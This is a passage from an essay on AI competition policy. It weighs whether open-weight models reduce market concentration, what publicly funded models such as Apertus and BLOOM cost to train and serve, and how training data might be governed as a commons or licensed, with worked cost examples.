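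Open models might help smaller cloud companies. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that adapting and running a model doesn't require the enormous data centres that training does. As developers shift from training their own models to adapting published ones, smaller cloud companies can compete for their business. The growth in OpenRouter's suppliers is consistent with this, but a supplier can itself rent chips from a large cloud company such as Amazon. CERRE also warns that developers who build on other companies' models come to depend on them.

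The cloud companies also own parts of the laboratories. Taboga points out that Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, and Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic according to court filings earlier that year. Later funding rounds have probably reduced both stakes. An ordinary HHI treats Google and Anthropic as wholly separate competitors, so it understates concentration to the extent that Google gains from Anthropic's sales. These links also protect the cloud companies against open models, because a customer who replaces Claude with an open model run on Amazon's cloud still pays Amazon.

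Established companies also have an advantage in reaching and keeping customers. A company that already runs people's email, documents or search can put its own model in front of them. Users build up chat histories, and firms spend months connecting a coding agent to their systems and deciding what it may access, all of which is hard to move to a new supplier. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives some idea of the resulting concentration, although it compares the two companies only with other start-ups and so leaves out Google and Microsoft.

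### Whether openness protects the giants

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI is in important ways closed. They accept that published models offer some transparency and let people reuse and adapt them, but say that a small company that downloads one still depends on large firms for computing power, data and programming tools. They also argue that large firms benefit, because the "open" label helps them ask for lighter regulation and outsiders who build on their models and tools improve their products for free.

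The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj reached a related conclusion the same year. They argued that an invention leads to a concentrated industry if the inventor can keep the knowledge secret, or if newcomers need other assets that established firms control. They expected a few large firms to dominate AI because, although knowledge about it spreads quickly, established firms control the computing power, data and customers. Publishing weights spreads the knowledge faster but does not give newcomers those other assets.

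A free open model could increase concentration. Suppose customers spend €60 million a year on closed models and €40 million on computing power from a single supplier. The free model then halves spending on closed models to €30 million. Because AI is now cheaper, people use twice as much of it, and spending on computing power rises to €80 million. The supplier's share of all spending goes from 40 per cent to 73 per cent, even though it released no model itself.

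Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the American railways and warns that if investment collapses, dominant firms could absorb weaker rivals unless regulators act first. A company that sells only models and has to compete on price with free ones would be an obvious takeover target.

Defenders of open models reply that these models can limit prices without winning many customers, as Patience argues, so market share is the wrong measure. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes the same argument by contrasting AI with Facebook, which people cannot easily leave because their friends are on it. A company using a model through software can change supplier by editing a setting. If the leading laboratories all raised their prices, many customers would move to a slightly worse but much cheaper model.

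The most a closed laboratory can charge for a task is then roughly

price of the open model + value of the closed model's better work + cost of switching

Suppose an open model costs $1 a task, a closed model saves the customer $3 a task in corrections, and switching costs the equivalent of 50 cents a task. The closed model's seller can then charge up to $4.50 a task before customers have reason to switch. If the open model improves until the saving is only $1, that limit falls to $2.50, even if nobody switches. A market can therefore be fairly competitive despite a high Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration based on market shares.

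The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives this argument some support. It calls the AI market "highly oligopolistic", but counts eight developers that now offer the best performance at some price point, compared with two developers three years earlier. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

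The limit seems much looser for the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale on Vercel on 3 September 2026 at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, when open models already processed most of Vercel's tokens. Kitson reports that two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. The formula allows for this because open models run some months behind, so work that only the newest model can do has no cheap substitute to hold the price down.

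The disagreement over how easily customers can switch models is partly about which customers are meant. Silicon Continent is right that switching is easy for a start-up that sends plain requests to a model. Taboga mentions one, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Switching is harder for a hospital with strict rules on patient data and a signed contract. The gateways' figures come mostly from customers like Lindy, so they probably overstate how much open models have changed the market as a whole.

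The two sides' claims are also more compatible than they seem. Open models can hold down the price of ordinary AI while a growing share of the remaining profit goes to companies that own chips, data centres and customer relationships. The evidence so far fits that combination fairly well. This outcome would help a clinic that needs an affordable model, but it would do much less for anyone who, like Leo, wants to spread control of AI.

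### What would count as proof

None of this establishes that open models caused the changes. Prices would have fallen anyway as training and chips became more efficient, and the number of developers might have grown without open releases. Proving that open models were the cause would require a good estimate of what would have happened if the weights had stayed private.

One way to estimate how an open model affects prices is to compare closed models that compete with it with closed models that don't. Suppose a new open model is good at writing code but cannot handle speech. If the price of closed coding models then falls by 40 per cent and the price of closed speech models by 25, the release might explain the 15-point difference. This estimate assumes that both prices would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage. Laboratories make the comparison harder by selling general-purpose models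 at one price per token, whatever the task.

Kimi K3 suggests a way to separate the effect of openness on prices from that of ordinary competition. Moonshot launched it as a paid service, with the weights scheduled for release later. Any price cuts that followed the launch were a response to a new competitor that was still effectively closed. Further cuts when the weights came out and hosts began to sell the model would be better evidence that openness itself lowers prices. But Moonshot had announced its plans, so rivals could have cut prices before the weights came out, and the two effects would be hard to separate completely.

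Researchers could also study government bans. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, so a researcher could compare what its agencies paid for AI afterwards with what similar agencies paid in countries without a ban. That would show how much the option of using DeepSeek saved buyers, but not how open models affect prices worldwide.

There seems to be no published study of this kind on concentration. Taboga, Longpre and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all describe what happened without isolating a cause. For now, the most informative evidence is where customers go when they leave a product, which competition authorities already use to judge how closely two products compete. When nine in ten of the teams using Claude Fable 5 on Vercel cut back in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. In July, Google lost more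 than half its share of the tokens that personal assistants used on Vercel, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. Open models were strong competitors in the cheaper part of the market but weak ones in the more expensive part.

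## Publicly funded models and computing power

Governments and other public bodies could also pay for AI. Meta and Alibaba have each released one model openly and kept the next closed, so a school system can't safely rely on what such companies give away. Even a model that stays open needs chips that most schools and clinics don't have. Supporters of "public AI" want public money to pay for models that stay open and for the computing power to run them, under institutions that answer to the public.

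### What supporters propose

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early proposal for a public option, a service that the government offers alongside private ones, as American states do with universities. The federal government would fund and direct the building of language models that any small business, charity or individual could use as a base. They said a single training run already cost more than $100 million, which ruled out nearly everyone except large companies and governments. They rejected the cheaper course of licensing models from the large companies, because the public would then learn little about how those companies had trained them.

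They complained that a $2.6 billion programme of computing and data for researchers, which a task force created by Congress had just recommended, would mostly serve the big technology companies. Yet their own plan would leave chips, cloud data centres and consumer products in private hands, so a federal laboratory would send much of its budget to the same companies. The laboratory would gain useful control over how the model is built but would still depend on its suppliers.

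In a white paper, the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of public-interest technologists, set three conditions for public AI: everyone can use the system free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over it, and stable funding keeps whatever it produces permanently public. The last condition goes beyond an ordinary open release, because a company can stop updating weights it has published, and a model that nobody updates soon falls behind.

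Few projects meet all three conditions. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, therefore proposes a "gradient of publicness". It places projects on six levels according to how open they are, what purpose they serve and who controls them.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares open components | Meta's PyTorch |
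| 2 | A company's platform also serves public goals | Hugging Face's model library |
| 3 | Public computing centres | The EU's AI factories |
| 4 | Datasets and tools built as public goods | Mozilla's Common Voice |
| 5 | A fully open model built on commercial computing power | Ai2's Olmo |
| 6 | Public data, model and computing power | Spain's Alia |

The gradient helps a ministry see what a project lacks, but it works less well as a ranking. It places Olmo above a government-owned computing centre, even though Olmo's developer, Ai2, is a private non-profit. *Rewiring Democracy Now*, an article on Schneier's website, points out that Ai2 is not under public control and relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. The top level is not wholly public either, since the Spanish supercomputer behind Alia runs on Nvidia chips.

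Schneier and Sanders were mainly concerned with who builds models. In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) worry more about whether open models reach anybody. They compare open weights to a library with so many free books that visitors can't find one without hiring a guide, so only people who can pay for the guide benefit. The guide stands for inference, further training, tools and a service that stays online, and they want public money to cover all of these as well as pretraining.

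They also say closed services can learn more easily from mistakes. A company that runs its own model can record where it fails and use those records to improve it. When dozens of hosts run an open model, each holds only a fraction of the records and seldom shares them with the developer. A public service with many users could collect these records in one place, though it would need its users' consent. Joshua Tan helps run such a service and several co-authors build publicly funded models, so they have a stake in the argument.

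Supporters disagree about how capable a public model has to be, and some documents are inconsistent on the point. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model whose abilities approach those of the best proprietary systems. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, also called *Public AI*, presents their proposals and says that public AI should not aim to compete with commercial systems, but it also calls for models "as close as possible to the frontier of capabilities". A model that nearly matches the best in the world would need a much larger budget than one that is good enough for a town hall.

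### The models so far

BLOOM was the first large test of a publicly funded model. BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to give researchers an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT models. It had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. The French state granted computing time worth about €3 million.

BLOOM's design was out of date before its training had finished. Its builders trained it on 366 billion tokens, about two for each parameter. Less than three weeks after training began, DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which implied that a model should have about twenty. DeepMind's constants imply that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two and a half times as much text would have used the same computation and reached a loss of 1.96, against 1.99 for BLOOM. Still, Tan and colleagues credit BLOOM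 and other projects on public supercomputers with setting off a wave of open work, including Stable Diffusion.

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-documented public model. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text is not in English. The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions and the scripts for preparing the training data, all under permissive licences.

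The team also accepted limits that most developers do not. They left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even where an older copy was available. And they used a method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when calculating the loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens, so it has trouble reproducing a passage word for word. In the team's tests, it did not do so even after training on a passage 128 times.

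A year after Apertus launched, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that it had more than four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived versions. By comparison, Tan and colleagues found that one small Llama model from Meta had six million downloads a month. Apertus was well behind open-weight models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

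People who use Apertus tend to care about more than raw ability. Ticino's government uses it to translate administrative documents. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and would rather not send them to a commercial provider. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages partly because it could find out exactly what data the model was trained on. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use the model to search years of cantonal debates for politicians who have changed their positions.

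Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used it in any client's project by September. Its main complaint was that the documents supplied did not support parts of the answers. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reduced this problem. Liip also traced one wrong answer, about Zurich's population, partly to the search software, which had fetched an old document. A public body that pays only for a model may therefore still lack other software that a reliable service needs.

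Ai2's Olmo models are as open as Apertus, but philanthropy has paid for most of Ai2's work. The largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 estimated that training it cost about $2.75 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Olmo 3 is much less widely used than Meta's Llama models. In January 2026 its small version had 170,000 downloads a month, a thirty-fifth of the Llama figure. Public money has become more important to Ai2. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised it $75 million to build open models for science, and Nvidia promised another $77 million.

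European countries initially used public supercomputers to train separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages. These worked for their languages, but Tan and colleagues conclude that the effort was too fragmented for any project to have enough computing power for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions with a budget of €37.4 million, is meant to address this fragmentation. It now has more than 10 million chip-hours on four large European systems. By early 2026 it had released mostly small reference models, and Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives funding from the project, call the quality of its models "unremarkable" compared with Qwen or Kimi.

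### Paying once to train and every year to serve

Apertus shows fairly precisely what a public training run costs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about eleven times as many as Chinchilla, and around 6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the chips would cost $12 million. The run also used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost only half a million dollars at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the wider project, including experiments and other models, received over 10 million chip-hours, worth over $20 million at the same rate. Neither total includes salaries.

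Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months before Apertus, is a reasonable frontier model for comparison. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If xAI's chips had worked only as efficiently as the Swiss ones, the training would have required 445 million chip-hours.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 million, on older chips | $2 million |
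| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $12 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 445 million | $890 million |

Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, has 10,752 of these chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied all of them for four years and eight months. Frontier runs since then have probably been larger.

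A developer that waits two years would need about 28 per cent of the computation to get the same result, if the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured in small models hold for large ones. A model as good as Grok 4 would then take about 126 million chip-hours and $250 million. That is 21 times what the main Apertus run cost, but a rich country could afford it, and a group of countries could afford it easily. The estimate covers only pretraining methods and data, and leaves out researchers' pay, failed experiments and most of the cost of reinforcement learning.

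Serving users is a different kind of expense, because it recurs every year and grows with success. Over Y years the total is roughly

total cost = K + Y × U × q × p

where K is the cost of training, U the number of users, q the tokens each uses in a year and p the cost of a token. Suppose a million people use a public model for 20,000 tokens a day each, at 40 cents per million tokens, about what people using models directly paid on OpenRouter in November. Serving them costs $2.9 million a year. Over five years that comes to about $15 million, slightly more than the $12 million for training.

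Suppose the same million people run agents that use a million tokens a day each. The bill rises to $146 million a year, and training becomes less than 2 per cent of the five-year total. Tokens usually cost less for agents, but even at a quarter of the price, a year of serving would cost three times as much as the entire training run. If the model becomes popular, a government that budgets only for training will have left out the larger expense.

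The Public AI Inference Utility, the non-profit service that Tan helps to run, has to deal with this now. It lets anyone use Apertus and some other public models for free. National and industry partners donate the servers, and the system sends each request to a machine with room for it. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* lists donated chip time and "advertising subsidies" as the support for free use. Public AI also plans paid tiers and hopes for state funding. Donations don't automatically rise with use, and the advertising is in tension with the warning by Tan and colleagues that users who do not pay are often the product.

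Public AI's *Try Apertus* lists the Swiss and Australian national computing centres as partners, along with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. According to AWS's partner blog, the Public AI utility expected thousands of simultaneous users at launch and had few engineers to prepare for them. The Swiss state trained the model on its own supercomputer, and some of the public therefore reaches it through AWS.

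Users could fund AI services themselves, without a company in the middle. Nathan Schneider, a professor of media studies in Colorado, noticed that inference needs little money up front and costs more only as people use it, which makes it suitable for a cooperative. Schneider (2026) describes founding one in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*. Members pay dues from $5 a month, and each gets $15 of credit and a vote, according to the Inference Cooperative's *AI, governed together*. Economists would call this a club, though here the members set the rules. If half the members paid $5 and half paid $15, the average would be $10, so the cooperative would cover its costs only if members used no more than two-thirds of their credit on average. The cooperative tells members that prices will have to change as use grows.

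### Public computing centres

Many governments have started by providing chips rather than models. Computing time that one person uses is unavailable to others, so a public computing centre needs a rule for who may use it. The $2.6 billion US plan that Schneier and Sanders criticised was for a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, in which researchers apply for time on government supercomputers and for services that companies donate. Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. In 2025 the foundation looked for an organisation to run a permanent version and offered up to $35 million over five years for its operating centre. That is a little over 1 per cent of the $2.6 billion the task force recommended, though it was not meant to pay for chips.

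SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, also provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Building the cluster would then require a further decision.

Some of the demand can be met without many chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric, another American public project, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers at different universities examine and alter their inner workings remotely, so they don't each have to pay to host a copy. Tan and colleagues cite it as a way for researchers without a supercomputer to study models whose weights have been published.

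The EU is spending much more. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give start-ups, companies and researchers access to AI chips and technical help. The planned gigafactories are far larger. In the European Commission's original design, each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, nine times as many as Alps. On 13 November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion. The Commission expects private investors to provide most of the money.

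In February 2026, Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, while Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. At the midpoint of each range, the three companies' plans total $505 billion. At $1.15 to the euro, the seven European gigafactories would cost $34.5 billion, which the three companies would together spend in 25 days. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because Amazon's figure includes warehouses, but it also understates it because the European total covers several years.

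Europe could nevertheless train a serious model with this equipment. One gigafactory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, even if its chips were no faster than the Swiss ones, and renting it for that long would cost less than 3 per cent of the €30 billion. The main obstacle is competition for computing time, because private investors will want paying customers, and a car maker or a bank will pay more than a university consortium.

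*Public AI* suggests that projects using public computing power should serve public goals, and that whoever benefits should follow the same principles of openness. This condition would help because it would set who may use the computing power and on what terms, as the rule on cows in Törbel does for the pasture. It would also discourage some of the private investors on whom the gigafactories depend.

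Switzerland has already had this argument on a small scale. At its busiest, the Apertus run used 4,096 chips, or 38 per cent of Alps, which other scientists also use. The project's 10 million chip-hours are about a tenth of what Alps can supply in a year. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people dispute the allocation.

### The digital public goods standard

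A funder could insist that what it pays for meets an existing standard. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank founded in 2019, keeps a register of open software, data, content and AI systems that help with the UN's development goals. To enter the register, a project has to show:

- relevance to the development goals;
- an approved open licence;
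- clear ownership;
- independence from closed components, or open alternatives to them;
- documentation;
- a way to get non-personal data out in an open format;
- compliance with privacy and other laws;
- use of open standards and good practice;
- a design that anticipates and prevents harm.

These requirements differ from economists' definition of a public good. A free program for cheating at cards is non-rival and non-excludable, but it would fail the first requirement and probably the last.

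At the beginning of 2026 the register held 241 entries, most of them software. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined why AI was almost absent. The Asian Development Bank commissioned the report and the UN University published it. The university's rector writes in the foreword that the standard's keepers had not formally recognised "a single AI system". But according to the summary, very few AI systems meet the standard, and the main text mentions a small number under tentative review. Probably some had come close but none had been fully recognised.

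Two requirements cause most of the difficulty, and the first is the licence. Reviewers can read an ordinary program's source code, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and developers often don't know where all of that data came from or have no right to republish it. A working group of the alliance recommended accepting a model only if it meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. All sixteen releases that Mozilla checked failed to meet that definition.

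The other obstacle is the requirement to prevent harm. Much of the harm from AI arises after release, when somebody retrains a model or uses it for a purpose its developer never considered. The working group asked for test results and a risk assessment, but these cover only the version the developer released. Stinckwich and colleagues add that nobody yet independently checks what developers report.

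They would replace the yes-or-no test of openness with a scale that describes each component, and would have the label reviewed over a system's life. The scale would describe partly open models more accurately, but the alliance would still have to decide how open a model must be to get the label. Their case for these changes rests on interviews, a workshop and a survey of only 37 people, so it is better evidence of where experts see difficulties than of how common each view is.

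For now, a government that insisted on full recognition could fund hardly any AI. A government could reasonably adopt only the requirements on licences, documentation and ownership, and test for harm in its own setting. It would also need to check whether the intended users can afford to run the system, which none of the nine requirements covers.

### Objections to spending public money

Critics ask why taxpayers should fund a mediocre model when Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot give away better ones. Tan and colleagues reply that companies may stop doing so, and cite reports that Llama 4 would be Meta's last open model family. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 weakens that example. But a ministry could not have predicted either decision, and this uncertainty supports their point.

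Public bodies can also cheaply adapt models that others have trained, as AI Singapore has done with several, including Apertus. For most countries, adapting a model, testing it locally and offering it as a service people can access is probably a better use of money than training one from scratch. Training from scratch makes most sense where the origin of the data matters, as in medicine or scientific research on the models themselves, or where commercial developers have neglected a language. Those needs would justify a few fully open models worldwide, or one per continent, but not one for every government.

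Another objection is that governments run technology projects badly. Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as counterexamples. These are selected successes, and Hubble went into orbit with a faulty mirror that astronauts had to correct three years later. GPS is also a poor comparison because one more phone picking up the signal costs the US government nothing, whereas one more person using a public chatbot adds to the cost of running it.

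Public spending may also strengthen the companies it is meant to offer an alternative to. The Swiss bought Nvidia chips, and European computing centres mostly do the same. *Public AI* concedes that some dependence on dominant suppliers of chips and cloud services is unavoidable. Tan and colleagues note that Meta also gains if the public pays for inference, because cheap inference makes the products built on it more profitable. Governments could buy jointly to get better prices, or favour smaller suppliers. But until someone else makes competitive chips, public AI gives the public control over models and data without much changing the chip market, the most concentrated part of the industry.

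Obsolescence is a serious problem for some uses and a minor one for others. Apertus 2.0 is due only in 2027, while commercial laboratories replace their best models every few months. A model that translates residence permits well enough in 2026 will do it just as well in 2030. But a hospital defending its network faces attackers whose tools keep improving, so an unchanged model becomes less useful to it every month. EPFL quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, saying that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That answers the concern about obsolescence for translation, teaching, public records and much research, but it doesn't help people who need protection from frontier systems or who want a say in how companies build them.

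Finally, a government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers. Schneier and Sanders admit that the US government is an imperfect guardian of data and the public's interests, but consider relying on it less risky than leaving AI entirely to companies. Full openness provides some protection, because outsiders can inspect the training data and retrain a model that a ministry has slanted. It protects people less when they use the model through an official website, because the operator can change the instructions added to every conversation without changing the published weights. Apertus's developers trained it to handle controversial subjects according to a public Swiss AI Charter. A published charter is easier to criticise than a company's private rulebook, but Leo's objection still applies if only a few people write it.

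## Training data as a shared resource

Thousands of website owners with no connection to Apertus blocked AI crawlers, which affected what the model learned. Outsiders rarely have that kind of influence over chips or weights. A few companies make the chips and a few assemble the training data, but millions of people write the text. Its owners can give the same text to both a public project and a company, or refuse either. This is roughly why Leo XIV suggested managing data as a shared good.

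Many owners already refuse to let developers use their text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2024 websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, a widely used collection of web text. A company that copied those pages in 2020 still has them, while a newcomer can use only what is left. Small developers also find it harder to withstand legal complaints. For example, Edwin Rijgersberg withdrew GEITje, a Dutch language model, after complaints about its training text.

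### Open data and a data commons

Anyone may use an open dataset, whereas the members of a commons decide who may take from it and for what purpose. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the confusion between the two to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. Hardin's pasture had no rules, but real shared pastures, such as Törbel's, usually have them.

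Somebody has to clean, document and host a shared dataset, and deal with complaints about it. Without this upkeep, harmful material can remain in the data. Researchers found that LAION-5B, an open collection of links to more than five billion captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline until they had removed the links they could identify.

Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tend to share eight features:

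- clear boundaries around the resource and its community;
- rules on use that suit local conditions and reflect what members contribute;
- a say in changing the rules for the people they affect;
- monitors who answer to the members;
- penalties that start small and increase;
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes;
- governments that respect the members' right to organise;
- several layers of organisation, where the system is large.

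Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, has built something close to this for recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud in a ten-day campaign, which produced over 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku also has about 1,000 hours of archive recordings, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that its speech-recognition system is 92 per cent accurate for te reo and 82 per cent for speech that mixes te reo and English.

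Te Hiku Media's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and nobody may use the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Under the terms for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian, and users may not build other Māori datasets or language models with the tool.

These rules set clear boundaries, and contributors get tools that work in their own language. RNZ (2024), the national radio broadcaster, published the conditions on archive recordings supplied to Te Hiku. They rule out financial gain and provide some monitoring by calling for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names. Contributors have a less direct say over the rules. The tribes own the organisation, but the licence allows Te Hiku to change it as it sees fit, without a vote of the people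 who read the phrases.

Penalties are the hardest part to copy from a village's shared pasture. Neighbours can see an extra cow and fine its owner, but a community can't see a laboratory train on a copied recording, and the remedy is a lawsuit. A community also controls only the data it holds, so Te Hiku's licence couldn't prevent OpenAI from training its speech model Whisper partly on Māori audio found online.

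Communities that control their data still need a way to pay for computing. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan is discussing with three tribes how they could take guardianship of a Māori text-to-speech model instead of releasing it publicly. A Wellington company has donated the hosting and computing power to run it, but only for a year.

Te Hiku had a favourable case because its contributors already belonged to a community with a shared aim, unlike the bloggers, journalists and programmers who write on the web. It also needed little data. At 150 words a minute, 1,300 hours of speech comes to about 12 million words, around a millionth of the text used to train Apertus.

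### What openly licensed text can do

Developers who want to avoid unlicensed text can use works whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow anyone to reuse them. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates and software. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. They then compared these with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

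The model's page, *Comma v0.1-2T*, gives scores on eleven tests for the larger run. Two of the tests are about writing code, and leaving them out changes the ranking:

| Model | All 11 tests | Without the coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekLLM | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Comma | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 51.6 | 58.0 |

Comma's lead over Llama 2 comes from programming, where much of the good material is openly licensed. It is slightly behind on ordinary language. It does badly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, probably because people rarely openly license the blogs, hobby pages and sports writing that help with it.

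These rival models were already old in 2025. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. There is far less openly licensed text than that, and Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Using DeepMind's scaling-law constants, a 7-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.02 after two trillion fresh tokens and 1.94 after 36 trillion, which matches Chinchilla, a model with ten times as many parameters.

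Data quality is a problem as well as quantity. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets and averaged each model's scores on eleven tests. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, scored 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the Common Pile's training mixture and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus.

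A dataset called MixtureVitae did much better, at 0.56. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of openly licensed text, government websites, other material the team judged legally low-risk, and many machine-written exercises in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Several of the same researchers also worked on the comparison, but it still shows a weakness in their dataset. MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu because of two tests that reward this kind of exercise, and on the other nine it scores 0.59 against FineWeb-Edu's 0.64. So permissive data can come fairly close to filtered web data, at least in small models, if developers choose and mix it well and accept a looser definition of permission.

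Standards for what counts as open differ even among the stricter collections. Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens in many languages, takes much of its scientific text from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex because its licence information is often wrong.

Libraries are also adding to the shared supply of training data. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard, about 242 billion tokens. At least 60 per cent of the scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so a model could learn a lot about law and literature from it but little about later developments such as antibiotics. In September 2026 the same Harvard group and the Boston Public Library released text from 1.47 million newspaper pages printed between 1795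 and 1930, which English (2026), in *Historical newspapers dataset released*, puts at just over 16 billion tokens.

Less training data is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of German, and *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) adds only 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training collection contained.

### Refusing, licensing and getting paid

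European copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for AI training unless its owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The usual form is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to access, but owners may use others. Van Oort and colleagues say no available crawler reliably recognises all of them. The law also permits copying when an owner has not stated a preference, which benefits developers because most people who write online have never heard of robots.txt.

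GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch model led by the research institute TNO, uses only text it has permission for. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that publishers of more than 30 news titles would supply their archives. TNO expected this to double its high-quality Dutch data. KB, the national library, supplied out-of-copyright text and received a seat on the project's content board in return. The publishers are not paid in advance, but they and other contributors will share half of the model's net licence revenue.

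Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) argues that half may amount to almost nothing. An unfinished version of GPT-NL scored lower on four Dutch-language tests than the smaller version of Apertus, which used the open web but respected opt-outs. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL did barely better than guessing, while Apertus scored 41 on a scale where guessing scores about zero. Apertus had more text and differed in other ways, so the results don't prove that the permission rule caused the gap, but they do show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still get a usable model.

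Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open knowledge, prefers a levy on the revenue of every commercial model trained on public information. If GPT-NL earned €2 million a year, its contributors would share €1 million, whereas a levy of 1 per cent on €1 billion of AI sales would raise €10 million. Some of that could go to libraries, public-interest media and writers too small to negotiate. In exchange, owners would lose the right to refuse the use of their work for training. A newspaper might accept that, but Te Hiku wants control of its recordings more than income from them, so a levy would need an exception for communities like this one.

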